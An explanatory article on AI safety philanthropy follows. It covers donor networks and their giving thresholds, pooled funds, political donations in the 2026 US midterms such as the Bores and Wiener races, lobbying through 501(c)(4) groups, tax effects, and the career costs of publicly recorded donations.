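Manifund suggests its regranting programme to people who give $50,000 or more a year and care about AI safety but do not know the field well. Donors can support all the regrantors, choose particular ones or propose a new one, such as a colleague whose judgement they trust. Manifund asks donors to contribute 5% towards its running costs, or $2,500 on a gift of $50,000. If it raises $5 million for 2026, it wants to give twenty of its regrantors starting budgets of $50,000 each, an amount that one donor at the suggested level could cover.

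In April 2025 Longview Philanthropy opened a service for people who want to give more than $100,000 a year to AI work and already accept the case for it. Donors have an introductory call with the chief executive or an AI grantmaker and then receive Longview's top grant recommendations, matched to their interests and circumstances. Some of these projects can take money only from donors in certain countries. Others are unlikely to get all they need from the largest funders, or would be more financially secure with more sources of income.

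Longview Philanthropy said that such gaps can make a gift several times as valuable as existing donors' money, and Coefficient Giving made a similar claim. Both were looking for donors at the time, and neither published a calculation.

The same donors can give to a private pool that Longview manages. Between December 2024 and September 2025 it raised $20 million and paid $11.1 million to 18 organisations, according to Longview Philanthropy's *Frontier AI Fund*. Each organisation received about $617,000 on average. A $100,000 gift would have been 0.5% of the money raised, so it would rarely have changed a decision. The fund had about $8.9 million left to spend. This reserve lets it respond to urgent requests, but a donor may want to ask how long a new gift is likely to go unspent.

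Longview's main clients give more than $1 million a year and may later give much more. Longview teaches them about the subject, introduces them to experts and other philanthropists, checks recipients, helps with payments and assesses results. The service is free to these clients, according to the EA Forum's profile *Longview Philanthropy*, which lists Open Philanthropy and several private donors among the supporters who pay Longview's running costs.

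Coefficient Giving has also offered free advice since November 2025. It has no firm minimum but focuses on major donors, as The Independent reported in *Billionaire Cari Tuna on why the organization she started ...* (2025). By 2026 it was advising dozens of other AI safety funders, some with billions to give, according to its article *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*. A donor with $50,000 can ask for advice but probably won't get much of its time.

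Meta Charity Funders, the best-documented donor circle, is only partly relevant to AI safety. It began in July 2023 and supports "meta" charities, which do good indirectly, for instance by raising money for other charities. At its launch, when it was called Meta Charity Funding Circle, it had about a dozen members who each moved $100,000 or more a year to such charities and met online about once a month. Members share applications and keep full control of their own gifts, according to the EA Forum's *Meta Charity Funders (MCF)* (2025). The circle was still taking applications in autumn 2025.

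Members of Meta Charity Funders gave $686,580 in its first round. In the third, the circle received 69 applications and funded 10, for a total of $362,893. Four members giving the expected $100,000 each could have supplied all of it. The comparison is slightly unfair, because the circle runs more than one round a year and members also give outside it. Still, multiplying the number of members in a circle by its threshold is an unreliable way to estimate how much it grants.

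In *Funding circle aimed at slowing down AI*, donor Greg Colbourn sought four to six people who wanted to slow down or stop AI development and would each commit about $100,000 over 2024. Members of the circle would have a monthly call and a group chat but make their own donations. Colbourn had already given more than $150,000 to such work and felt isolated as a donor. A reader later asked whether the circle had gone ahead, but the thread contains no answer.

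*We're building grantmaking.ai* (2026) presents the newest attempt, a public online database of AI safety projects meant mainly for people who have $100,000 to $10 million or more to give but lack inside contacts. Organisations update their own profiles, including how many months of funding they have left, and experienced reviewers publish their top picks with reasons. Matt Brooks, a software entrepreneur, leads the project, and an unnamed donor pays for it.

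| Network | Yearly sum | What the sum means | What donors get | Who pays the running costs | Date of terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catalyze Impact, Seed Funding Circle | $15,000 | Capacity, no duty to give | 3 to 6 proposals a round, or the choice of expert regrantors | Catalyze, which raises its own funds | December 2024 |
| Catalyze Impact, Investor Network | $20,000 | Capacity, no duty to invest | Pitches from new companies | Catalyze, as above | December 2024 |
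| Manifund, regranting | $50,000 | Suggestion | Regrantors who choose the grants | Donors are asked for 5% | Mid-2026 |
| Longview Philanthropy, AI recommendations | Over $100,000 | Intended giving to AI work | Top recommendations and access to the Frontier AI Fund | Longview's supporters | April 2025 |
| Longview Philanthropy, full advising | Over $1 million | Current giving, with room to grow | Teaching, introductions, checks and assessments | Longview's supporters | April 2025 |
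| Meta Charity Funders | $100,000 | Expected minimum, no duty to give | Shared applications and meetings | Unclear; Ambitious Impact, a charity incubator, runs it | August 2025 |
| Colbourn's proposed circle | About $100,000 | Proposed commitment | Monthly call and group chat | Members' own time | For 2024 |
| Coefficient Giving's advice | No firm minimum | Focus on major donors | Free advice and recommendations | Coefficient Giving | November 2025 |
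| grantmaking.ai | $100,000 to $10 million or more | Intended users; the site is public | Profiles of projects and published reviews | An unnamed donor | April 2026 |

### Why networks set thresholds

Staff have to hold a first call with each member, answer questions and help with paperwork. If that work costs $1,000 a year per member, it equals 1% of a $100,000 gift, about 7% of a $15,000 gift and all of a $1,000 gift.

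If a network spends $1,000 on each member and is prepared to spend at most 5% of giving on that cost, it needs gifts of at least $20,000 per member. With a limit of 1%, it needs at least $100,000. Manifund's 5% contribution would just cover the $1,000 on a gift of $20,000, but would bring in $50 on a gift of $1,000.

Small gifts cannot pay for personal service, as the figures for a fund with no minimum gift show. In 2025, 2,171 people gave $1.5 million to Longview's public fund, an average of about $690 each, according to Longview Philanthropy's *Join 2000 people donating through the ECF*. If Longview had spent a hypothetical $1,000 of staff time on each donor, it would have spent about $2.2 million, more than they gave. A public fund works at that scale only if its donors need almost no individual attention. Even so, Longview decided in 2026 to close the fund and concentrate on major donors,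 according to Longview Philanthropy's *Emerging Challenges Fund*.

Wages are the smaller part of the cost of advising a donor when staff could be moving larger sums instead. The *AI safety funder bulletin* projects that Longview will direct $350 million in 2026 and lists 13 staff. At 1,700 working hours a year each, that is about $16,000 per staff hour. At that rate, a donor of $100,000 justifies about six hours of attention and a donor of $10,000 less than forty minutes. The figures are rough, and an additional hour of work probably moves less money than the average hour. The calculation still explains why an adviser may turn away a donor who is willing to pay for the call.

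Coefficient Giving is also short of experienced grantmakers. It closed an open call for proposals so that staff could work on strategy and recruit people to lead new projects, though it would have preferred to keep the call open as well. As long as experienced grantmakers are this scarce, giving thresholds are likely to stay high even if more donors are willing to give.

Thresholds also keep groups small enough for frank discussion. A dozen people can discuss a confidential plan on a monthly call, but founders would be less open in front of two hundred. However, wealth is a crude test of who will contribute useful judgment. An AI researcher who gives $3,000 a year may judge a technical proposal better than a banker who gives $100,000. Meta Charity Funders partly allows for this by admitting grantmakers and advisers who direct other people's money. It has also invited people who cannot attend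 regularly to apply for access to its email list, group chat and database of applications.

### Shared work and shared mistakes

As in a lottery or a pooled fund, one person's investigation can serve everyone in a network. Suppose ten donors are considering five new groups, and investigating each group properly takes 40 hours. If every donor investigates all five, they spend 2,000 hours in total. If one evaluator investigates them and each donor spends six hours reading the results, the total is 260 hours. The founders also save time, since they answer the same questions once instead of ten times.

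Members may also hear of projects that never appear in public, so a network is most useful to donors who would otherwise see only organisations with a fundraising page. Brooks's team argues that most AI safety funding opportunities sit in private emails and chat channels, and that donors outside those circles often can't tell whether a group is fully funded or about to close. The team has a reason to stress this, because its website is meant to solve the problem. But Becker's grant to Robert Long also supports the claim, since Long was unsure whether he should even ask AI companies for the access his research needed.

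The same closeness makes it easy for members to copy one another. Suppose nine members each have a 60% chance of judging a proposal correctly. If they judge independently and follow the majority, they are right about 73% of the time. If eight of them copy the most confident member, the group is right 60% of the time, the same as one person alone. Members can guard against this by writing down their scores before they talk. Deferring to experts has a similar drawback. If ten donors all let the same regrantor decide for them, their money in effect becomes a single fund run by that person, however diverse the donors are.

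Organisers may also favour their own projects. Catalyze selects the founders, trains them, and then presents them to the circle. Catalyze Impact's *AI safety incubation program applications open* advertised access to the circle as one of the attractions of the training. Catalyze also judges itself partly by how much its organisations raise, so it benefits whenever a member gives to them. It knows these founders far better than an outside evaluator could, and it admitted only a small fraction of more than 200 applicants. But members see only the groups it chose, so they cannot compare them with the ones it rejected. Members can defer to independent regrantors, but this helps only if the regrantors are free to recommend funding none of the proposals, or a group from elsewhere.

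Meta Charity Funders avoids part of this problem with open applications, which let members see requests from organisations that the circle's hosts did not create. Longview is tied instead to Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), which has helped pay for its work, and Longview's recommendations are meant to complement what the largest donors fund. That may make it well informed about what those donors leave unfunded, but a donor who wants a second opinion on Coefficient Giving's judgement should look elsewhere.

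Longview shows the report on its Frontier AI Fund only to people considering a gift of more than $100,000. Longview says that keeping reports private lets its funds support riskier, more ambitious or confidential projects. Some policy work and research on dangerous capabilities does need discretion. But without the report, outsiders can't compare the fund's 18 recipients with those of a fund that reports publicly, or warn donors about any of them.

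A commenter on Longview's November 2025 post endorsed the Frontier AI Fund but not Longview's Digital Sentience Fund, which pays for work on whether AI systems can have experiences. The commenter expected the second fund to support loosely aimed research and recruitment. Its manager replied that they agreed on the long-term goal and that he would rank the work the commenter favoured near the top, but he also thought broader research and recruitment were among the best ways to reach that goal. Readers had no list of the fund's past grants, which would have told them more than this argument about what it would probably support.

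Brooks's team wants to make such information public by default. When a reader asked about the downsides, a team member acknowledged that low-quality reviews could steer money to harmful projects, public criticism could hurt people, and applicants might turn the site into a popularity contest. The team thought it could manage these problems but had not yet decided how to handle negative comments.

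For a donor with $15,000 to $50,000, a circle is worth trying mainly for its proposals and the other members' questions. Catalyze doesn't require members to give, so the donor risks little beyond a few hours and can leave if every proposal comes from the same source. For a donor with more than $100,000, Longview's private report is a good reason to take the introductory call, even if the donor later gives elsewhere.

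### What smaller donors can do together

Several people can sometimes meet a threshold as a group. Catalyze's circle accepts organisations as well as individuals, so five friends who each give $3,000 could ask to send one representative. Donors can also pool money through a donor lottery. If twenty-one people enter $5,000 each, the winner has $105,000 to allocate and can ask Longview for its recommendations, though Longview describes its service in terms of yearly giving and might decline a one-off donor.

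A group can also form its own circle, without staff or a threshold. Colbourn suggested that members rank the value of each successive $10,000 given to each project. Suppose ten people have $3,000 each, $30,000 in all, and agree on these scores for three projects:

| Project | First $10,000 | Second $10,000 | Third $10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 4 | 2 |
| B | 8 | 7 | 1 |
| C | 5 | 3 | 3 |

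If everyone gives to the most exciting project, A receives all $30,000 and the gifts score 16. An even split scores 23. The best plan gives $10,000 to A and $20,000 to B, for a score of 25. The members can then divide the payments and each give directly to a charity, so nobody has to hold anyone else's money.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund uses a more elaborate version called the S-process. Each participant states how valuable every project would be at different levels of funding, and software looks for a fair division that best satisfies those preferences. Funders can change their contribution or withdraw after seeing everyone's evaluations. This reduces the incentive to wait for someone else to pay, because each funder can see what the others intend. Ten friends can get most of that benefit from a shared spreadsheet, though the quality of the result will depend on how well they score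 the projects.

The AI Safety GiveWiki let donors pool what they knew without meeting. It combined the donation records of more than 200 people with later evaluations of the projects they had backed, and gave donors whose past choices turned out well more influence over its recommendations. About 50 people with a combined budget of $614,401, an average of roughly $12,300, said they wanted to use the results. The organisers thought a newcomer who registered their donations would probably influence less than 10% of that money. Only 14 users were trying to shape the recommendations at the time, so a few people's preferences could have had a large effect.

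Grantmaking.ai now offers something similar for new projects. In June 2026 it opened a $1 million round with Manifund for grants of $5,000 to $50,000, and it plans to publish every application, review and decision. Anyone can read the reviews before giving, including people who give far less than the site's intended donors. A small donor who works in AI can also write reviews, which may influence more money than their own gift.

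Single funds ask for far less than networks. The Transformative AI Fund, which EA Funds launched in 2026 as the Long-Term Future Fund closed, accepts gifts of any size. EA Funds argues that a lone donor mostly hears about organisations with communications staff, which tend to need more money least, and has to pay nearly the full cost of checking and processing each grant. It concedes that some well-connected donors may find better opportunities than a fund would. The new fund began with about $1 million and expects most of its grants to be under $150,000. It has promised quarterly reports, starting before the end of 2026, and a donor without strong views could reasonably wait for the first.

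The AI Safety Research Fund, which began taking donations in 2025, offers subscriptions from $10 a month. Jaeson Booker, its founder, wants to reach people such as software engineers who earn $100,000 to $300,000 and have no obvious way to give to AI safety. The fund planned to support individual researchers and unconventional projects, with a short application for grants of up to $20,000. It set no firm limit on the share of donations it could spend on running costs, and it rejects formal cost-effectiveness estimates as mostly a way to justify intuitions after the fact. Donors therefore depend heavily on the judgement of Booker and his advisers. Asking for a list of grants and the year's running costs would help them decide whether to subscribe.

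## Political donations and lobbying groups, 2025 and 2026

The law caps how much each person can give a federal candidate, whereas a very rich donor can give more than everyone else in any of the funds and networks described so far. For the 2025 and 2026 elections, the Federal Election Commission's limit was $3,500 per election. A primary and a general election count separately, so one person could give a candidate up to $7,000. The commission adjusts the limit for inflation every two years, so anyone planning gifts for 2028 can look up the new figure in early 2027.

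Campaign workers call these direct gifts hard money, and the candidate's own staff decide how to spend it. A super PAC may raise and spend unlimited sums on a race, but it may not coordinate its spending with the campaign. In Transformer's *AI safety’s ‘hard money’ may be its secret weapon in the midterms*, the strategist Brendan Steinhauser, who has worked for both, explains that candidates want a fully funded campaign first and friendly super PACs second, because a clumsy outside advertisement can backfire. (Transformer is a news site about AI, and Coefficient Giving is its main donor.)

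US citizens and permanent residents may give to candidates, PACs and super PACs, unless they hold a federal contract in their own name. Foreign nationals without permanent residency may not. Companies, charities, private foundations and donor-advised funds may not give to federal candidates. Donor-advised funds hold much of the money that AI company staff plan to give away.

| Recipient | Limit per person | Tax-deductible | Donor's name public |
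|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate for Congress | $3,500 per election | No | Yes, once gifts pass $200 |
| PAC that gives to candidates | $5,000 a year | No | Yes, once gifts pass $200 |
| Super PAC | None | No | Yes, once gifts pass $200 |
| 501(c)(4) social welfare group | None | No | Usually not |
| 501(c)(3) charity | None | Yes | Usually not |

Groups that lobby for AI laws are often 501(c)(4)s. Private foundations face tax penalties if they earmark money for lobbying. Coefficient Giving can fund such groups but has done so sparingly, though it granted $3 million to Americans for Responsible Innovation in August 2024. Companies and individual billionaires can legally give a 501(c)(4) as much as they like. A small donor's advantage is therefore more secure in hard money, where the law caps contributions, than in lobbying, where it lasts only as long as richer donors hold back.

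### The case for Alex Bores and Scott Wiener

In October 2025 Eric Neyman, who was assembling a group to rank political donations by their effect on the long-term future, published appeals for two candidates within three days. The first was for Alex Bores, a New York state legislator entering the race for the House of Representatives. Bores was the lead sponsor of the RAISE Act. The version the legislature passed required developers of the most expensive AI models to follow a safety plan and report serious incidents. It also barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of killing or seriously injuring 100 people or causing $1 billion of damage.

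The second appeal, *Consider donating to AI safety champion Scott Wiener* (2025), was for the California state senator behind SB 1047, an AI safety bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, and SB 53, a transparency law that passed in 2025. Neyman expected an opportunity as good as Wiener's campaign only about once a year. He still rated Bores slightly higher, mainly because he was surer that Bores would keep AI safety as his top priority. Wiener has written more than 100 laws, on subjects from housing to drug prices, according to the Los Angeles Times' *State Sen. Scott Wiener to succeed Pelosi in San Francisco House seat* (2026).

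Neyman estimated that about $190,000 would add one percentage point to Bores's chance of winning. The district is so safely Democratic that the primary decides the seat, and he expected about 90,000 people to vote in it. He put the chance that Bores would lose by fewer than 1,000 votes at 1.6%. If advertising wins one extra vote for every $300, then $300,000 would win 1,000 votes and raise Bores's chance of winning by 1.6 percentage points.

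Besides paying for advertising, early donations can help a campaign win endorsements. Unions and politicians prefer to endorse candidates who look able to win, and a campaign can show this by announcing a large first-day total. A rival candidate, Erik Bottcher, had raised $683,000 on his first day, and 98 donors giving the maximum could have beaten that. Political operatives told Neyman that early money was worth two to four times as much as late money. Because operatives gain when donors hurry, he used multipliers near the bottom of that range, 2.5 for launch day and 2 for the rest of 2025. He then took off about 10% because a strong start might provoke more opposition.

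In his final estimates, Neyman put the cost of raising Bores's chance of winning by one percentage point at $85,000 on launch day and $105,000 later in 2025. He thought there was a 50% chance that the true launch-day figure was between $40,000 and $170,000. At $85,000 per point, a $7,000 gift on launch day raised Bores's chance of winning by about 0.08 percentage points, or 1 in 1,200. Half of that gift was for the general election, and a candidate who loses the primary has to return that half. Since Neyman thought Bores had only a 20% chance of winning, the donor would probably get $3,500 back.

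He estimated the value of a victory by multiplying four guesses:

- Wise rather than unwise decisions by the US government would lower existential risk by 5 percentage points.
- Congress accounts for 10% of the importance of those decisions.
- Bores would make Congress 2% better on AI.
- His chances of reaching higher office, such as a cabinet post, would double the total.

The product is a reduction in existential risk of 1 in 5,000. Combined with the first calculation, this implies that a $7,000 gift would lower the risk by about 1 in 6 million.

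Research on elections could at least estimate the price per vote, but one member's effect on Congress is much harder to estimate. If Bores would have improved Congress by 0.2% instead of 2%, the whole result would be a tenth as large. Neyman also made a comparison that avoids some of these guesses. At $85,000 per percentage point, a full victory has a notional price of $8.5 million, which he thought could start about ten new careers in AI governance. He preferred to have Bores in Congress. That is still a judgement, but a donor who knows Washington can assess it.

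The appeal also asked people to donate up to $7,000 on the day they first heard of the candidate. Neyman apologised for this and said that anyone who felt unprepared should wait, although waiting would reduce the gift's effect by about 20%.

### A four-point defeat

Employees of AI companies gave unusually large amounts directly to candidates' campaigns. By the end of March 2026, Anthropic employees had given Bores $186,000 and Wiener more than $110,000, according to Transformer's analysis of federal filings. The median gift from an Anthropic employee to any campaign was $3,500, the legal limit for one election. By June, employees of AI companies had given Bores more than $450,000, equal to about 64 gifts of $7,000, the limit for a primary and general election combined.

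Outside groups spent far more. Leading the Future, a network of super PACs, wants light regulation and a single set of national rules that overrides state laws. Its main donors include the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Public First, a rival network with backing from Anthropic, wants stronger safeguards. The sums below come from Transformer's *What Alex Bores' defeat tells us about AI politics*, written just after the June primary.

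| Source | Side | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs and Democracy PAC, part of Public First | For Bores | Over $13 million |
| You Can Push Back, funded by the crypto executive Chris Larsen | For Bores | $3.3 million |
| DREAM NYC, funded by AI workers and others | For Bores | $2.5 million |
| AI company employees, in hard money | For Bores | Over $450,000 |
| Leading the Future | Against Bores | Over $8 million |
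| Michael Bloomberg, former mayor of New York | For Micah Lasher | At least $10 million |

Bores lost to Lasher, a state assemblyman, 39% to 35% with most votes counted. Lasher had been the favourite from the start and had endorsements from the governor and the retiring congressman.

Neyman's forecast gave Bores an 80% chance of losing, and neither a loss nor a win could have shown whether it was right. His estimate concerns the difference that extra money makes, and nobody can rerun the primary without that money. Bores's odds on the prediction market Kalshi rose from 10% in November, when Leading the Future entered the race, to 31% on the day before the vote. But Lasher's rose too, from 61% to 68%, as other candidates faded. The attacks on Bores also brought him national attention and wealthy defenders, so they may have helped him as well as hurt him.

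The result makes the assumed cost of $300 a vote look doubtful at large sums. At that rate, the $19 million from friendly super PACs would have won Bores about 63,000 votes. If turnout matched Neyman's forecast of 90,000, he received only about 31,500. Even at $600 a vote, the super PACs' money would have won him about as many votes as he received in total. Spending on that scale must have had steeply diminishing returns, and the opposing side's money cancelled some of its effect. Neyman had expected a hostile super PAC to spend about $2 million if it joined the race, roughly a quarter of what Leading the Future spent.

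Small donors can do little about totals this large except give early. A $3,500 gift on launch day could help a little-known candidate hire staff and win endorsements. By June, the same gift went into a race in which super PACs were spending thousands of times as much. Early donors, however, have to choose before anyone knows how strong the candidate is.

The value of donating to a candidate also depends on who is likely to win otherwise. Lasher campaigned on AI safety too, though less prominently, and promised to support a pause on data centre construction. If he does half as much for AI safety in Congress as Bores would have done, a Bores victory would have been worth half as much as one over an opponent with no interest in the subject.

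Carrick Flynn, whom many effective altruists supported, also lost a Democratic primary for the House in 2022, despite ample money. Some supporters later suspected that heavy spending by a super PAC linked to Sam Bankman-Fried had made him look like an outsider's choice. Bores, by contrast, had already won elections in New York. Two defeats are weak evidence about the average effect of a donation. A useful estimate would need dozens of races in which donors gave for reasons unrelated to the candidate's chances.

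### Wiener's victory and the November elections

Wiener defeated Connie Chan, a fellow Democrat endorsed by Nancy Pelosi, for the San Francisco seat that Pelosi is vacating. His priorities for Congress include ensuring that people, rather than large companies, decide what works for the country on AI. Public First gave $3 million to a committee supporting him, according to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*, which summarises a TechCrunch report. But he also had the support of the state Democratic Party and years of local name recognition, so an individual donor has little basis for claiming a share of the credit.

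NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* reports that Public First said it spent more than $63 million in total on the midterms, and that 10 of its 17 congressional candidates won. Manny Rutinel, an architect of Colorado's AI law, also won. Leading the Future spent at least $54 million, and 41 of its 48 candidates won.

Leading the Future backed many candidates in safe seats who would have won anyway, so its higher success rate (85% against 59%) may overstate its influence. According to Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, most of its general election money went to such seats. Two linked super PACs spent $4.8 million supporting the Republican Darline Graham in a contested Senate race, which she lost.

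According to *Election results*, from a tracker run by the journalist Molly White, super PACs funded by crypto and AI interests achieved their goal in the primaries for 80 of 88 seats, or 91%, but only 72% of their money was spent on the winning side. The groups spent heavily in contests they could lose and spread smaller sums across easy ones, so here too the win rate overstates their success.

Electing a candidate also doesn't guarantee the policy a donor wants. In Florida, Leading the Future spent more than $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, the governor-elect, who then supported state AI regulations that the group's funders oppose. A new member of Congress who wants to regulate AI needs a majority in the House, 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, and usually the president's signature, while an opponent needs to block the bill at only one of these points. The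 two new members who wrote state AI laws will enter Congress in January with expertise that few members have, but in the near term their best chance of influence may be to shape details of bills that would pass anyway.

The Bores race led Brockman to withdraw a planned $25 million gift to Leading the Future, after an outcry from OpenAI employees. Even a losing campaign can make it harder for the other side to raise money, an effect that Neyman's model left out. The network still ended the cycle with just over $20 million in the bank and intends to spend again in 2028.

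### The argument for 501(c)(4) groups

One argument that circulated on the EA Forum in 2026 is that donors should stop supporting AI safety research and fund political advocacy instead. Research charities already receive large sums, including more than $30 million in commitments to FAR.AI and nearly $40 million from Coefficient Giving to ML Alignment and Theory Scholars, but no company has to adopt what the researchers find. On this view, laws can require every developer, including those that would rather save the money, to use a safety method, and can slow development enough for research to catch up.

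Companies and trade groups spent more than $100 million lobbying the federal government on AI in 2025, while the biggest AI safety 501(c)(4), the Center for AI Safety's Action Fund, spent $310,000. The author sees the failure of the GAIN AI Act as one result of this imbalance. The Act would have made chipmakers fill American orders before selling to countries of concern. It passed the Senate as part of a defence bill but was dropped from the final version after Nvidia lobbied against it. The author concludes that individuals should fill the funding gap, since foundations mostly cannot and Coefficient Giving mostly will not.

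The ratio of more than 300 to 1 exaggerates the gap because it compares hundreds of organisations with a single group. Many of them lobby on matters such as copyright or government contracts, where they may not be opposed to AI safety. Comparing individual organisations is fairer. Eight large technology companies together spent $36 million on federal lobbying in the first half of 2025. That is about $9 million each at an annual rate, or 29 times the Action Fund's total, though it covers everything they lobby on, not just AI. The gap is still wide, but donors cannot tell from its size what an extra $10,000 would do for a lobbying group.

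Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, the 501(c)(4) at the centre of the Public First network, which was about 65 times the Action Fund's lobbying budget for 2025. By November 2026 the network had reported more spending on the midterms than Leading the Future, so the claim that the safety side was not putting up a fight was out of date for elections. A $10,000 gift was about 0.016% of Public First's $63 million.

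Anthropic's $20 million donation to Public First Action came with the condthat it not be used to influence federal elections. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who’s funding them* concluded from filings in 2026 that at least $5.5 million the group passed to super PACs must therefore have come from other donors. The condition matters to small donors because money is fungible. If Anthropic's donation can cover the group's educational work, the group can spend an unrestricted $10,000 gift on elections, whatever the donor intended.

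Election spending does not replace meetings with legislators and their staff, so lobbying may still be short of money. Donors can partly check this in the public reports that organisations lobbying Congress file every quarter, which show how much they spent. Need also varies by group. Almost no donors with modest budgets can give to ControlAI, which briefs lawmakers on the risk of extinction, because it accepts only gifts of $100,000 or more.

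Readers of the argument objected that the line between research and advocacy matters more than tax status. PauseAI US and MIRI both campaign for limits on AI as 501(c)(3) charities, and PauseAI US is among the groups said to need money. Charities may also do some lobbying. Under one optional set of tax rules, a charity with a budget of $500,000 may spend $100,000 on it. Donors can therefore often fund advocacy and still get the tax deduction. The author replied that 501(c)(4)s still have fewer alternative funders, because foundations and employer matching schemes can more easily support charities that campaign.

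The argument also undercounted policy work among charities. It included only three policy grants from Coefficient Giving's 2025 list, and a reader quickly named several more, including grants to GovAI and the Center for a New American Security. These organisations study policy and mostly do not lobby, so the correction weakens the claim about research funding more than the claim about lobbying.

### Five times as good?

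Zach Stein-Perlman, who advises donors on politics, estimates that gifts to the best politicians and PACs do roughly five times as much good as gifts to the best 501(c)(4)s. He has not published the basis for this figure. He may have to keep some of his reasoning private because a campaign's opponents could use it, but donors then have to rely on his record. Neyman's case for Bores is not independent support, because Stein-Perlman commented on it before publication. Stein-Perlman offers advice to people considering $20,000 or more in political gifts. Under the $7,000 limit, a donor giving that much to candidates would have to split it among at least three.

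Political gifts and gifts to 501(c)(4)s are not tax-deductible, so the same after-tax cost covers a smaller gift than it would to a charity. The multiple only has to make up for that difference, so a donor choosing between politics and a charity does not need to know whether it is 5 or 3.

From 2026, donors who itemise their deductions on a federal tax return can deduct only the part of their charitable gifts above 0.5% of their income. For someone with no other charitable gifts that year, the personal cost of a gift to a charity is

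cost = *G* − *t* × (*G* − 0.005 × *I*)

where *G* is the gift, *I* is adjusted gross income and *t* is the donor's tax rate. The formula applies when the gift exceeds the floor.

A single person who has an income of $150,000, already itemises and pays 24% on their last dollar can deduct $9,250 of a $10,000 gift to a charity, because the first $750 is not deductible. This saves $2,220 in tax, so the gift costs $7,780. The same person could instead give that $7,780 to a 501(c)(4), or give $7,000 to one candidate and $780 to another. The political gift does more good if each dollar achieves at least 1.29 times as much as a dollar given to the charity.

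Most Americans take the standard deduction instead of itemising. In 2026 it is $16,100 for a single person, who may also deduct up to $1,000 of cash gifts to charities ($2,000 for a married couple filing together). A $10,000 gift then saves only $240. Some people have just enough other deductions for a large gift to make itemising worthwhile. If their other deductions come to $8,000, the $10,000 gift brings the total to $17,250, which is $1,150 more than the standard deduction and saves $276.

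| Donor with $150,000 income and 24% rate | Cost of a $10,000 charitable gift | Multiple a political dollar must reach |
|---|---|---|
| Already itemises | $7,780 | 1.29 |
| Takes the standard deduction | $9,760 | 1.02 |
| Itemises because of the gift, with $8,000 of other deductions | $9,724 | 1.03 |

Tax barely affects the choice for a donor in the second or third row, but it matters much more to the rich. Someone with an income of $5 million who gives $1 million to charity saves about $341,000 at the top deduction rate of 35%, so a political donation would have to do 1.52 times as much good per dollar to match it. State income taxes can raise all these multiples.

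A donor who gives shares that have risen in value to a charity or a 501(c)(4) avoids the capital gains tax due on a sale, but a donor who gives them to a campaign does not. These federal rules are new for 2026, so donors should check their own case against the Internal Revenue Service's current guidance or with an accountant.

Fees can also reduce a gift. ActBlue, the main donation platform for Democratic candidates, keeps about 4%, or $280 of a $7,000 gift. Neyman at first suggested bank transfers to avoid the fee, but he stopped because so many people who planned a transfer never completed it.

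### Public records and government careers

The Federal Election Commission publishes a searchable record of people who give a campaign more than $200. This record can hurt the career prospects of donors who may want to work in government. *Considerations around career costs of political donations*, a guide based on conversations with experts and people with first-hand experience, distinguishes political appointees from other government staff. About 4,000 political appointees work directly on the president's agenda, and the White House screens them for loyalty. The guide reports a story of someone who lost a fairly important appointment over a $25 gift to Hillary Clinton years earlier.

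The other kind of job is in the civil service, which employs about 2.4 million people and cannot legally reject applicants for their politics. The guide's author suspects that the Trump administration sometimes does so anyway, and makes an informed guess that giving more than $10,000 to Democrats makes it about 20% harder to get such a job. The author had not heard of a small donation keeping anyone out of the civil service, and thought that donation history mattered little for technical posts.

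Neyman turned the trade-off into a rule for people considering a $7,000 gift. Let *p* be the chance that a person will later seek a federal job, and *r* the good they would do there as a share of the good Bores would do in Congress. He estimated a 50% chance of an administration that screens donors and a 20% chance that it would then reject a technical researcher because of a gift, so a donor who later applied would face a 10% risk of rejection for it. Weighing this risk against the benefit of giving $7,000 to Bores and to similar candidates later, he concluded that a technical researcher should give if *p* × *r* is below 2%. The threshold is 1% for policy researchers, because employers are more likely to check their politics.

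A researcher with a 10% chance of seeking a federal job, who would do 3% as much good there as Bores would in Congress, scores 0.3% (10% × 3%). That is below the threshold for a larger gift, so they should give. For a $500 gift, the threshold falls to about 0.14%, so the same person should not give. The guide similarly advises people who would give less than $500 a year not to bother.

The guide also has a points quiz for technical people who might suit a Republican administration. It adds points for things like a security clearance, seniority and sympathy with Republican ideas, and subtracts them for past gifts to Democrats. It advises those who score 11 or more not to give to Democrats, though they may give to Republicans. The author calls this method "kind of silly" but expects it to work better than half an hour of unaided thought. Giving to both parties does not make a donor look neutral,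 so people who want to keep the option of some political appointments do better to choose one party and stay with it.

### Partisanship, secrecy and doubtful laws

Donors who support the candidates most committed to AI safety will mostly support Democrats, which could make the issue partisan. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, reports that Democrats won control of Congress, but they still need Republican votes to get most laws past a Senate filibuster. Donors can respond by looking for Republicans with a record on AI safety. Public First supports candidates in both parties, including Representative Celeste Maloy of Utah, a Republican who has introduced legislation on testing AI systems for nuclear risks. Worry about AI is also too widespread to be confined to one party: two-thirds of voters in NBC's exit poll expected it to do society more harm than good. Advisers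 who recommend candidates to hundreds of people can address the risk of partisanship better than one donor with $7,000 can, because the risk comes from the overall pattern of gifts.

Public First Action asks AI companies to be more open but does not name most of its own donors. Leading the Future names everyone who gives to its super PACs, but it also funds a 501(c)(4), Build American AI, that keeps its donors private. Michael Cohen, an AI policy researcher who publicly gave $500,000 to Public First's super PAC, told Transformer that using a 501(c)(4) this way "seems pretty standard". That is true of American politics, but it does not address the criticism that voters cannot tell who is trying to persuade them.

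The same secrecy can protect small donors. For example, someone who may apply for a government job can give to a 501(c)(4) without leaving a public record, and can ask the group not to spend the gift on elections. A donor who thinks secret money damages democracy can instead give to a candidate or a super PAC, which publicly report donors' names. Before giving to a 501(c)(4), it is reasonable to ask for its largest sources of income and how much it passes to super PACs, and to hesitate if it refuses.

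Many people also think the laws these candidates favour are mistaken. Leading the Future argues that a single national framework would protect the public while keeping the United States ahead of China, and its allies fear that a different law in every state would hold back American companies. Supporters of the RAISE Act reply that it was aimed only at developers who spend more than $100 million training a model, so it would spare small firms. Some of them worry that the law is too weak to prevent a catastrophe on its own.

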